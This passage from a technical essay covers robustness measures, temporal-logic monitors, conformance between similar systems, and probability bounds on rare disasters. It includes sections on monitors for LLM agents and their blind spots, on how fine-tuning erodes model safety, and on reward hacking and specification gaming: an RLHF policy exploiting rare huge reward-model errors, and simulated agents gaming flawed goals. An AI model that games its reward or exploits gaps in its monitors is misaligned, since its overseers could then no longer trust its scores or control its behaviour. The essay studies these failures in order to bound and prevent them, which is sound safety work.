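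The robustness value of a cumulative rule is found by sorting the margins. For example, the value of "at least five of these seven readings are below 10" is the fifth-largest margin. If the margins are 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2, the value is 1. It would still be 1 if the last margin were −200, because the rule allows two bad readings and doesn't limit how bad they are. The electrical standard avoids this problem by setting an absolute ceiling, and its steps roughly follow how damage depends on both voltage and time.

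The table compares these measures for a limit of 10 degrees and one reading per second:

| Run | Largest excess | Sum of excesses (weighted edit distance) | Seconds above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second at 12 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One hour at 12 | 2 | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| Three seconds at 20 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| **Fits harm that depends on** | the peak | the total | the duration |

Switching between some of these measures takes little work. Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues (2018), in *An Algebraic Framework for Runtime Verification*, give a single monitoring algorithm in which replacing "maximum" with "plus" turns a score for the worst moment into an accumulated one. Choosing between the measures is harder because it requires knowing which kind of harm to expect.

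### When an assumption fails once

Linear temporal logic is a simpler language, for statements that are either true or false at each step. Engineers often use it for rules of the form "if a always holds, then b always holds", where a is an assumption about the surroundings and b is what the system must do. For a delivery drone, a might be "the satellite signal is available" and b might be "the drone stays inside its permitted area".

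If the signal drops out for one second, the statement "a always holds" becomes false. In ordinary logic, an if-then rule with a false condition counts as satisfied, so the rule is satisfied even if the drone leaves its area and never returns.

Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider designed robust linear temporal logic to fix this. It replaces true and false with five truth values, which Mascle, Neider and colleagues, in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, write as strings of four bits. For "a always holds", the values are:

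| Value | What happens to a |
|---|---|
| 1111 | It holds at every step |
| 0111 | It fails at some steps but eventually holds forever |
| 0011 | It keeps failing and recovering forever |
| 0001 | It holds at least once but eventually fails forever |
| 0000 | It never holds |

An if-then rule gets the best value, 1111, when the value of its second part is at least as high as that of its first. Otherwise it gets the value of its second part. After one lapse in the satellite signal, "a always holds" has the value 0111, so "b always holds" must have a value of at least 0111 for the rule to get 1111. The drone may therefore leave its area for a while, as long as it eventually returns and stays. If it keeps leaving and returning forever, the rule gets 0011.

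This is a clear improvement, but the values are coarse. One lapse and a million lapses both give 0111. The lapses in a and b don't have to coincide, so the drone could leave its area a year after the signal dropped out and the rule would still get 1111. If the drone hits an aircraft on its only trip outside the area, "b always holds" still gets 0111, the second-best value.

The five values also help with monitoring. An ordinary monitor outputs "satisfied", "violated" or "undetermined". For some rules, it can reach a point after which the output stays "undetermined" whatever happens next. One such rule is "Inspectors check the pump again and again, forever", because any finite record could continue with more inspections or with none. Mascle and colleagues note that 44% of the formulas in an earlier experiment by Bauer and colleagues were unmonitorable in this sense. All of them are monitorable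 under the robust reading.

The monitor now reports "yes", "no" or "unknown" for each of the four bits. For the pump, the first inspection rules out the worst value, 0000, but the monitor still cannot determine whether the inspections will continue. The rule still counts as monitorable, because the robust definition requires only that, from any point, the trace can continue in a way that leaves at least one bit known. That bit may not be the one that matters most to the operator. Mascle and colleagues also show that some rules are monitorable under the ordinary reading but not under the robust one.

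### Closed sets, dense sets and late disasters

Rules like these concern infinite traces, so we may want a distance between infinite traces too. A common choice is 2⁻ⁿ for two traces that agree on the first n states and differ at the next, so traces that agree for longer are closer.

Alpern and Schneider proved that, under this distance, safety properties are exactly the closed sets of traces, meaning sets that contain every trace at distance zero from them. They also proved that liveness properties are exactly the dense sets, which have members arbitrarily close to every trace. Any finite beginning of a trace can be continued so that it satisfies a given liveness property, such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

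A trace that breaks a safety property is never at distance zero from it. This follows from the definition in the first section, because some finite beginning of such a trace cannot be continued into an acceptable one. If the shortest such beginning is three states long, every acceptable trace differs from this one by the third state, and at least one agrees with it on the first two. The distance to the property is therefore 2⁻², or 1/4.

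Every trace is at distance zero from every liveness property, so this distance can't measure how badly a system violates one. For example, given a trace in which no request ever gets an answer, we can keep its first n states and then answer every request. The result is an acceptable trace at distance at most 2⁻ⁿ from the original, and n can be as large as we like. The same argument works for every other trace and liveness property. Engineers can make violations detectable by adding a deadline. "Every request gets an answer within 60 seconds" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect a violation as soon as the deadline passes.

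A trace that violates a safety property is at a positive distance from it, but that distance is often misleading. If a chemical plant explodes at state 101, its trace is at distance 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (less than 10⁻³⁰) from "the plant never explodes", while a trace in which a warning light fails harmlessly at state 3 is at distance 1/4 from "the light always works". If an explosion does the same harm H whenever it happens, a proportional bound needs a constant L of at least H × 2¹⁰⁰ to cover an explosion at state 101, and twice as much for each further state. No single constant works, so the property is brittle under this distance. A proportional bound exists only if the harm shrinks at least as fast as the distance, which halves with each step of delay.

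Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, in "the train doors open eventually, but never while the train is moving", the first clause is a liveness property and the second is a safety property. A monitor can catch any violation of the safety property, but no finite record can prove a violation of the liveness property.

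### Quantitative and approximate safety

*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends this theory to properties that give each trace a number instead of a yes or no. In the paper's terms, such a property is safe if a finite part of the trace is enough to refute any wrong claim that the number is at least v, and co-safe if the same is true of claims that the number is at most v. The shortest response time is safe because one answer after 3 seconds refutes the claim that every answer takes at least 5 seconds. The longest response time is co-safe because one answer after 70 seconds refutes the claim that no answer takes more than 60 seconds.

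The long-run average response time is neither safe nor co-safe. After ten years of one-second answers, the average over an infinite trace could still be anything, because no finite part of the trace affects it. If a supplier promises only a long-run average, no monitor can prove that the supplier broke the promise. A monitor could prove a violation if the supplier promised an average for each day instead.

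Approximate safety allows some error in the number a property assigns to a trace. A property is α-safe if every claim that overstates this number by more than α can be refuted from a finite part of the trace. It is β-co-safe if the same holds for claims that understate it by more than β. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if a property is both, and its value on an infinite trace is a limit of real values on finite parts, then a monitor with finite memory can track it to within any error larger than α + β. The monitor follows the trace until the remaining possible values are close enough together, then stops updating its answer.

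One of their examples is discounted safety, which gives a trace the value 1 if it never breaks a safety rule and 1 − 2⁻ⁿ if the violation becomes certain at step n. A violation at step 1 gives 0.5, and one at step 20 gives about 0.999999. A monitor with an allowed error of one in a million can therefore stop after 20 steps, because later events can't change the value by more than that. If the rule is that a reactor never melts down, the monitor would meet its error bound and still miss every meltdown after step 20.

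### Graded monitors for AI agents

Language models increasingly act as agents that send messages, change files and call other programs. Researchers have begun to monitor these actions as traces. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what these agents may do.

Many of the monitors don't measure how badly a rule is broken. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which restricts what the model can generate so that its actions follow rules about their order. On several benchmarks, the agents obeyed the rules every time and did no harm. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes a monitor that can check an action against hundreds of rules in plain English. It returns "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each, so an auditor can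 see which rules the agent broke but not how badly.

Yes-or-no logic also limits which rules one can write. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, which treats a conversation with a language model as a trace and checks it against rules about the past. Such a system can check that an alarm goes off within a fixed number of steps. According to the survey, this logic cannot directly express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window, because it cannot do arithmetic.

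Some recent monitors do measure degrees of satisfaction or violation. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the minimum and maximum rules to embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network produces from what a robot perceives. For example, a rule might require the embedding of the robot's view to stay at least 0.5 away from that of a reference image of a staircase. The margin would be the actual distance minus 0.5. The monitor doesn't need an exact map of the staircase, but its margins are in units of the embedding, not metres. A large margin means little if the network's distances for dangerous and safe views are very different from what a person would expect.

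*Confidence over Time* (2026) treats a language model's confidence at each step of its reasoning as a signal. If the confidence is 0.9, 0.8, 0.55 and 0.9, the score for the rule "always at least 0.6" is −0.05, because the lowest value is 0.05 below the threshold. The score helps in judging how far to trust an answer, but it does not depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

*ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the probability that an agent will reach an unsafe state, so that it can intervene before that happens. It learns a simplified model of the agent's behaviour, with a probability for each move from one state to the next. Like a shield that relies on estimated probabilities, it is only as reliable as its estimates. The probability also doesn't reflect how severe the harm would be. Suppose the monitor intervenes when the risk is above 10%, and the unsafe states include both sending a duplicate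 email and deleting a company's database. It would intervene at a 12% chance of the duplicate email but not at a 5% chance of the deletion.

*Agents as Software* (2026) distinguishes violations that a monitor can still correct, such as relying on old data, from irreversible ones. Ideally, a graded monitor for agents would account for whether a violation can be corrected and how severe the damage is.

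*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) comes closest to measuring harm itself. It compares the state of a computer system before and after an agent's run, lists the changes the agent had no permission to make, and rates the severity of the damage, with a cost in dollars where possible. It scores success at the task separately, so an agent that completes its task but changes something outside its scope still fails. An agent that does nothing causes no damage but gets no credit for the task. The method cannot prevent damage because it needs the final state.

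## When a guarantee carries over to a similar system

Engineers often check one system and then use a slightly different one. They may verify a simplified mathematical model and then run the real machine, or test a language model and then release a version with extra training. The guarantee for the first system helps only if the second behaves enough like it.

*Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) gives three reasons why checking B directly may not be enough for computer-controlled physical systems such as car engines. A part from another company may come with too little information about its workings for a proof. Some requirements exist only in plain-language test plans. And nobody specifies everything a complex system should do, so B could meet every written requirement and still do something unwelcome that A never did. The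 paper therefore also uses conformance testing, which means giving A and B the same inputs and measuring how far apart their traces are.

### Transferring a temporal rule

A useful distance between traces must allow for small differences in timing. Suppose A's output jumps from 0 to 100 and B's does the same a hundredth of a second later. The largest difference at any moment is 100, though few engineers would call the two systems far apart. Abbas and colleagues call two traces (τ, ε)-close if, for every moment in either trace, the other trace has a value within ε of it at some moment no more than τ away. The two jumps are close with τ = 0.01 seconds and ε = 0.

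*Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) gives rules for rewriting a temporal-logic formula that A satisfies as a looser formula that B satisfies. But two systems can be close in this sense even if nearby events happen in a different order. If a warning lamp flashes a tenth of a second before a valve opens in A, and a tenth of a second after it in B, the traces are still close with τ = 0.2 and ε = 0, but B breaks the rule that the warning comes first, which A satisfies.

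Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, use a stricter distance that keeps events in order. It allows us to stretch and compress one trace's timeline, but not to rearrange it. The Skorokhod distance is the smallest δ for which some stretching moves no moment by more than δ and leaves no difference in value above δ. (Time and value have different units, so engineers first choose a scale for each.)

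If system B's trace is less than δ from system A's, and A's satisfies a formula, then B's provably satisfies a formula with the same structure but looser value limits and time windows. A limit on a single value loosens by δ. A time window from a to b becomes one from a − 2δ to b + 2δ, because the events at its two ends can each move by δ in opposite directions.

For example, suppose that whenever the pressure in A exceeds 8, the flow reaches 3 within 5 seconds. If B's timing stays within 0.1 seconds of A's and its values within 0.2, then whenever the pressure in B exceeds 8.2, the flow reaches at least 2.8 within 5.2 seconds.

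This is a proportional bound, though L can be larger than 1. For example, a limit on x + 10y loosens by 11δ when x and y can each change by δ. Engineers can allow for the difference by proving a slightly stricter limit for A than they need for B. If B must stay at or below 10 and its values are within 0.2 of A's, proving that A stays at or below 9.8 is enough.

Applying the theorem to every input requires an upper bound on the distance between the systems, but testing gives only a lower bound. Deshmukh and colleagues' tool searches for inputs that drive two simulated systems far apart. If the largest distance it finds is 0.2, the true maximum is at least 0.2 and could be much larger. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) partly addresses this with statistical tests that have a stated confidence level, and it also covers systems that behave randomly.

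Searching for differences can still be informative. In one of the case studies by Deshmukh and colleagues, two models differed only in the numerical method that solved their equations. That difference was enough to break a requirement on settling time, the time the output takes to come to rest near its target.

### Bounded disturbances

Sometimes system B is system A with a disturbance, such as wind or extra heat. Control theorists call a system input-to-state safe if a bounded disturbance can push it only a bounded distance outside its safe set, and if that distance shrinks to zero as the disturbance does.

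Consider again a cooling system whose temperature must not exceed 105 degrees. Let h be 105 minus the temperature, and suppose the controller ensures that h never falls faster than 0.5h degrees per minute. At 101 degrees the temperature may rise by 2 degrees per minute, at 104 by half a degree, and at 105 not at all. Without a disturbance, h therefore never drops below zero. Now add a heat source that warms the system by up to 1 degree per minute. The guarantee becomes

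rate of change of h ≥ −0.5h − 1

When h is −2, the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall any further. The temperature therefore never exceeds 107, and with half the disturbance it would never exceed 106. This bound is also proportional, with 2 degrees of overshoot for each degree per minute of extra heat.

The controller's guarantee also has to hold outside the safe set. At 107 degrees, the guarantee requires enough cooling to lower the temperature by 1 degree per minute. The cooler in Xiang and colleagues' example lowers it by only 0.5 degrees per minute, so if the extra heat never stopped, the temperature would keep rising by 0.5 degrees per minute.

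Xiang and colleagues express the loss of safety from a sensor attack as a ratio. For the car in the first section, the 10-metre attack leaves half of the 20-metre margin, so the ratio is 0.5. They prove an upper limit on how much margin an attack can remove, based on the distance between the possible behaviours of the original system and those of the attacked system.

### Counting only the differences that matter

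The standard simulation metric is the largest distance between a model's path and the real system's path, over all the situations and controllers under study. If engineers enlarge every obstacle and shrink every target by that distance, any plan that is safe for the model is also safe for the real system. Because the metric is a worst-case distance, it can be needlessly strict.

Suppose a drone strays up to 2 metres from the path its model predicts in open air, but only 30 centimetres near obstacles. The standard metric is the largest deviation, 2 metres, and adding that margin around every pillar may leave no route through a building.

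Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers for Systems*, count only the runs in which the model meets the specification and the real system does not. They take the largest margin by which the model meets the specification in any of these runs. If, in the worst case, the model clears a pillar by 0.3 metres and the real drone hits it, then requiring the model to meet the specification by just over 0.3 metres is enough to carry the guarantee over to the drone. They prove that, for common types of controller, no smaller margin works if the same margin has to apply everywhere.

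In the simplest example, a system with two coordinates must finish within 0.5 of a target. The model's first coordinate is always correct and its second is often wrong, but in the real system the second is always on target. So whenever the model finishes within 0.5 of the target, the real system does too, and the new metric is 0. The standard metric is 0.43, so under it the model would have to finish within 0.07 of the target to guarantee the same for the real system.

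They estimate the metric by running 2,964 random scenarios. With 99.9999% confidence, the resulting margin fails in at most 1% of scenarios drawn in the same way. Because the metric depends on the specification, engineers must measure it again for each new task, whereas they can reuse the standard metric for any task.

### When feedback breaks the inference

A controller that works with one component can fail badly with another, even if the two components behave similarly on their own. The controller reacts to a component's output, so once it is connected, differences in output lead it to send the two components different inputs.

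Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* has a good example. Component P₁ has the transfer function 100/(s + 1), so a constant input of 1 makes its output rise smoothly towards 100, covering 63% of the distance in the first second. Component P₂ has the transfer function 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²), which adds two lags of 0.025 seconds each. With the same input, the two outputs never differ by more than about 4.5.

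We now connect each component to the simplest controller, unit feedback, which sets the input to the target minus the output. P₁ settles within a few hundredths of a second. P₂ swings about seven times a second, and the swings double in size about every half second. Near that frequency, P₂'s lags delay its output by half a cycle, so a correction that should cancel a swing reinforces it. Each swing returns around the loop about 1.2 times as strong. If we replaced 100 with 80 in both transfer functions, P₂'s swings would die out and both systems would be stable.

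Two systems can also behave very differently without feedback but similarly with it. P₃ has the transfer function 100/(s − 1), and its output grows exponentially when its input is constant. After ten seconds its output is above 2 million, while P₁'s is about 100. But under unit feedback with a target of 1, P₁ settles at 0.99 and P₃ at 1.01.

Zames and El-Sakkary introduced the gap metric in 1980 to measure similarity under feedback. It represents each component by the set of all finite input and output signals that can occur together. The gap is small if every pair of signals in one set has a close match in the other, relative to the size of the signals. A stable component and an unstable one can therefore be close, because feedback keeps both of them to signals that nearly coincide. Vinnicombe later devised a version that is easier to compute, which gives these values:

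| Components | With the same constant input | Under unit feedback | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ and P₂ | Never more than 4.5 apart | P₁ is stable, P₂ is not | 0.89 |
| P₁ and P₃ | Apart without limit | About 0.02 apart | 0.02 |

Every stable feedback loop has a stability margin between 0 and 1, and its controller also stabilises any component whose gap from the original is below that margin. For P₁ with unit feedback, the margin is about 0.71. This guarantees that unit feedback also stabilises P₃, but not that it stabilises P₂. The theorem covers linear components and guarantees only stability, not that a temperature or dose stays within a particular limit.

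### Errors that accumulate

Small differences can also build up over time. Suppose each step adds a new difference of ε between A and B, and the system neither magnifies nor shrinks earlier differences. After T steps, the traces can be Tε apart, which is 1 unit when ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000. If the system magnifies existing differences by 1% per step, the gap can reach about 2,100 units. If it shrinks them by 1% per step, the gap never exceeds 0.1 units, however long the system runs.

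In imitation learning, a program learns by copying an expert, such as a human driver. Suppose that in situations the expert gets into, the program chooses a different action with probability ε per step, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. One mistake may take the car somewhere the expert never went, such as the edge of the road, where the program has no examples to copy. It may then do badly for the rest of the trip.

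The probability that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, and the extra cost is at most the number of steps left. Multiplying these and summing over all the steps gives an expected extra cost of at most εT(T + 1)/2. Ross and Bagnell proved a simpler bound of T²ε in 2010. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, their bound is 1,000, which is the most that 1,000 steps can cost, so it rules out nothing. The first bound is about 500. The actual expected extra cost is about 368 if the mistakes are independent and the program never recovers from its first one, and 1 if it always recovers at once.

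Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2011 how to avoid the quadratic growth. Their method, DAgger, lets the program act, has the expert say what it should have done in the situations it reached, and adds the answers to its training data. If a single mistake adds at most u to the later cost, the bound is on the order of uTε. For u = 5, this gives 5 instead of 1,000. But ε is now the rate of mistakes in situations the program itself reaches, which may be higher, and the expert has to be available to answer questions.

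Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that ordinary copying can also do much better than T²ε. They consider programs that apply the same rule at every step and learn from complete demonstrations with a standard loss function. In the simplest case, the expected extra cost is at most on the order of R log(N)/n, where R is the largest possible cost of a run, N is the number of candidate rules and n is the number of demonstrations. If a whole run can cost at most 1, longer runs do not require more demonstrations.

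### Rules about probabilities need slack

Some specifications set limits on probabilities. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) studies a robot on a slippery surface with dangerous edges. It uses a rule with one probability inside another, which might require that, with probability at least 90%, the robot always stays in places from which it has at least a 60% chance of avoiding the edges until it reaches its goal.

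A rule like this can fail after a tiny change in behaviour. Suppose every route passes through a spot where the robot's chance of avoiding the edges is exactly the required 60%. If a slightly different policy lowers that chance to 59.99%, the spot no longer qualifies and no route satisfies the inner condition. The outer probability then falls from 100% to zero, though the robot is in hardly any more danger.

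Ohlmann and colleagues prove a continuity lemma that avoids this problem by adding slack. If one policy satisfies a safety rule with every probability threshold raised by at least κ, then any policy close enough to it satisfies the original rule. With κ = 0.01, for instance, the first policy would have to achieve 91% and 61% for the lemma to guarantee 90% and 60% for policies close to it.

"Close enough" refers to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same event. Even when this distance is small, the policies can behave completely differently after some rare sequence of events. The proof therefore groups together all the sequences after which the policies differ substantially, shows that they are unlikely, and uses the slack in the outer threshold to cover them. Each increase in the size of the formula multiplies the distance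 the proof permits by κ/4, which makes it 400 times smaller when κ = 0.01, though a larger distance may still be safe.

The lemma also compares the policies over entire runs, so small differences at each step may add up to a large one. If two policies have a 0.1% chance of acting differently at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that they differ at least once in 1,000 steps is 63%. The lemma is most useful when a designer can control the whole run. Ohlmann and colleagues use it to show that a policy with finite memory can do nearly as well as one that remembers everything.

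### Fine-tuned and compressed language models

Companies often fine-tune a language model that has passed safety tests, training it further on their own data. Others compress the model to make it cheaper to run. None of the theorems above shows that the new model is still safe. Applying them to it would require bounds on how much its behaviour has changed and how much harm a change of that size can do.

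In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained five models to respond safely, four of which had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The further a model moved from its original, the lower its safety score, though the scores of larger models fell less.

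They measured the change by KL divergence, an average of the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Most of their fine-tuned models were within 0.3 per token (a word or part of a word) of the original, and the models' helpfulness also dropped sharply around that distance. KL divergence adds up over an answer, so 0.3 per token comes to 150 for an answer of 500 tokens, which is a very large distance between two distributions over whole answers.

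Sabbaghi and colleagues try to make the original model safer to modify. Their training method maximises the worst average score that any model within a KL divergence of ρ could have. For small ρ, this is approximately

average score − √(2ρ) × standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two models both have an average safety score of 0.95, but the standard deviation is 0.2 for the first and 0.05 for the second. With ρ = 0.02, the first model's average could fall by about 0.04 and the second's by about 0.01. The first model gives more very bad answers, and fine-tuning can make those more common. The loss grows with the square root of ρ, so making ρ a hundred times smaller makes the loss only ten times smaller.

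In their experiments, models trained in this way kept substantially more of their safety after several kinds of fine-tuning. But the method limits only the average change over all prompts. A fine-tuned model could stay within ρ = 0.02 by changing by 2 on 1% of prompts and not at all on the others. If that 1% includes the dangerous requests, a small average change is little evidence that the model is still safe.

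Whether a model stays trustworthy after compression depends on how it is compressed. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that models with weights rounded to 4 bits were about as trustworthy as the originals. Rounding to 3 bits or removing half of the weights made them significantly less trustworthy. These results are for particular models and tests, so they do not guarantee that another model will stay as safe at 4 bits.

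A company could combine the original model's test results with a measured distance between the original and modified models, but this gives a weak bound. Suppose 3,000 tests with no harmful answers support a rate below 0.1% for the original, and the total variation distance between the two models' answers on the same prompts is 5%. The modified model's rate could then be as high as 5.1%. Another 3,000 clean tests, this time on the modified model, would again support a rate below 0.1%. Retesting is the better choice here, but comparing the two models' answers outside the safety tests also helps, for much the same reasons that Abbas and colleagues give for comparing machines.

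## Close probability distributions and rare disasters

In the last example, a total variation distance of 5% allowed the rate of harmful answers to rise by five percentage points. That increase might be acceptable for rude replies but is far too much for a disaster that should almost never happen. Limiting some other measures of the distance between two policies protects much better against rare events. Limiting KL divergence, which AI companies commonly use in training, protects less than one might expect.

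Suppose experienced operators run a chemical plant and have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an explosion each day. Their behaviour is the trusted policy, T. The plant's owner trains a new policy, N, to increase output while keeping it close to T. T(x) and N(x) are the probabilities of an outcome x under the two policies. The maximum probability of an explosion under N depends on how we define "close".

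### Three limits on a one-in-a-billion disaster

If the total variation distance between N and T is at most 0.001, no event's probability differs by more than that, so the probability of an explosion is at most 0.001 plus one in a billion, or about one in a thousand. This is a million times the original risk, and the risk can rise that far in practice if the new policy pursues a flawed goal. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that when a policy maximises a goal within a limit on total variation, only actions that are optimal for that goal become more likely. If a dangerous action is the single best one for the goal, its probability can rise by the full amount the limit allows.

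KL divergence is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the probability ratio:

KL(N || T) = Σ N(x) ln(N(x)/T(x))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. To see what a limit of 1 nat allows, we can group all outcomes into "explosion", with new probability a, and "no explosion". Grouping outcomes never increases KL divergence, so a has to satisfy

a ln(a/10⁻⁹) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≤ 1

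If a is 0.059, the first term is 0.059 × ln(59,000,000), or 1.056, and the second is −0.057. They add up to 0.999, so the limit allows an explosion on about 6% of days.

This is so high because the logarithm of 59 million is only about 18. Making the trusted policy safer hardly helps. If its risk were one in a billion billion, a KL divergence of 1 nat would still allow an explosion on 2.7% of days. A finite KL divergence, unlike a small total variation distance, guarantees that anything impossible under T stays impossible under N, because the ratio of their probabilities would otherwise be infinite.

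A ratio bound requires N(x) ≤ R × T(x) for every outcome x. If R is e, or about 2.72, an explosion with a probability of one in a billion under T has a probability of at most about 2.7 in a billion under N. A KL limit of 1 nat requires the natural logarithm of N(x)/T(x) to be at most 1 on average, while a ratio bound of e requires it to be at most 1 for every outcome.

The table adds a common fault, such as a late delivery, that the trusted policy causes 10% of the time:

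| Limit on the new policy | Highest probability of the explosion | Highest probability of the common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 10.1% |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 5.9% | 69% |
| Ratio of e | 2.7 in a billion | 27% |

A KL limit of 1 nat is much looser overall than a total variation limit of 0.001. Pinsker's inequality gives a fairer comparison. It states that total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a KL limit of 0.000002 nats keeps total variation within 0.001. This KL limit allows the probability of an explosion to rise to about 4 in 10 million, which is much lower than the one in a thousand that the total variation limit allows but still 400 times the original risk.

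### Additive bounds and ratio bounds

If every loss is between 0 and H, changing the distribution by a total variation distance of δ raises the expected loss by at most δH. Under a ratio bound of R, the expected loss is at most R times what it was, however large the biggest loss is.

Suppose that under a trusted policy, late deliveries cost a shop up to $100 a day and $20 a day on average. A total variation of 0.001 from that policy can add at most 10 cents to the average, while a ratio bound of e would let it rise to about $54. Now suppose an explosion would cost $10 billion, and the trusted policy's expected cost from explosions is $10 a day. A total variation of 0.001 lets this rise by $10 million a day, while the ratio bound lets it rise only to about $27. Additive bounds are therefore better for common losses with a modest maximum, and ratio bounds are better for rare and very large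 losses.

Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people, has versions with each type of bound. Its pure form uses a ratio bound, so adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, if a damaging result has a one in a billion probability without your record, its probability with your record is at most about 2.7 in a billion.

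A looser version also allows an additive term, δ. Suppose a hospital has a million patients and, in each data release, publishes each patient's entire record with probability one in a million. This satisfies the looser version with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million, but each release exposes one patient on average. To rule this out, δ must be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

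### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a type of agent designed around a ratio bound. It ranks the trusted policy's actions by how well they serve a stated goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 0.01, the agent picks from the best 1% of what a person might do. With q = 1, it copies the trusted policy, and as q approaches zero, it picks the best action that the trusted policy might take.

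The guarantee has a short proof. The quantilizer gives every action a probability of either zero or T(a)/q, except that it may give less to actions on the boundary of the top fraction. So Q(a) ≤ T(a)/q for every action a. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ T(a) c(a)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted policy. This bound holds for every such cost, including those the designers never thought of. With q = 0.01, the risk of an explosion rises to at most one in 10 million. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, adds that no strategy with the same limit on cost does better at the stated goal. This is because the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

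An easy way to get a similar guarantee is to draw n actions from the trusted policy and take the best. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so it is at most n times as likely as under the trusted policy.

These guarantees depend on how safe the trusted policy is. If ordinary operators cause an explosion on one day in a thousand, the limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is one day in ten. If they cause one on one day in a hundred, the limit is every day, and the quantilizer reaches it if the dangerous actions also produce the most output.

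Another problem arises when a trusted policy's benefits normally cancel out its costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides an action's true value into the stated goal and a hidden part that the designers left out. Suppose 99% of trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden cost of 99. The trusted policy's hidden value averages zero, so it looks harmless, but a 0.01-quantilizer could choose only from the harmful 1% and lose 99 every time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only an exact copy of the trusted policy has any guarantee.

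Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed goals. In one, a jumping robot got its reward for leaning forward, and a program that maximised this reward leaned over and fell. The quantilizers got better true scores than the maximisers on all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than simple imitation on the jumping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The programs learned from 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per task, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

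The guarantee can also fail when an agent makes many choices. Suppose the plant explodes only if nine particular valves are open, and the trusted policy leaves each one open 10% of the time, independently of the others, so the probability of an explosion is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. If open valves increase output, a 0.1-quantilizer that sets each valve separately will open all nine, and the plant will explode every time. Each valve is ten times as likely to be open as under the trusted policy, which makes an explosion 10⁹, or a billion, times as likely.

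A quantilizer that instead chooses among complete settings of all nine valves causes an explosion with a probability of at most ten in a billion. It gains less output, because its single factor of ten has to cover all nine choices. Separate choices are safe when the harms simply add up, as they would if each open valve leaked a little. Designers therefore need to know whether a harmful combination of choices exists, but they may not have this information.

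### Errors in the reward

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns from people's judgements to score answers, and the language model then learns to get high scores. A penalty on the language model's KL divergence from the original model is supposed to stop it from exploiting scoring mistakes.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any target, however high, and any positive limit, however small, some policy has an average reward above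 the target and a KL divergence from that model below the limit.

For example, suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³. Under the original model, an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A new policy that produces an error that large in 1% of its answers gains at least 10 units of reward on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. A policy that produces an error above a million in one of every 100,000 answers also gains at least 10 units, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the distribution were not heavy-tailed, and the probability of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats for either policy.

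If true quality is light-tailed, its average can hardly rise when the KL divergence is so small. The average reward then grows without limit while the answers get no better on average. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, and the higher reward comes from a few that the reward model mistakenly scores very highly.

The result is much better when error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average quality of the best policy then grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This can fail when error depends on quality. In one of their counterexamples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and only answers with quality between −1 and 1 have errors, which average zero with a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from these middling answers with large errors, so selecting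 for them gives an average quality of zero.

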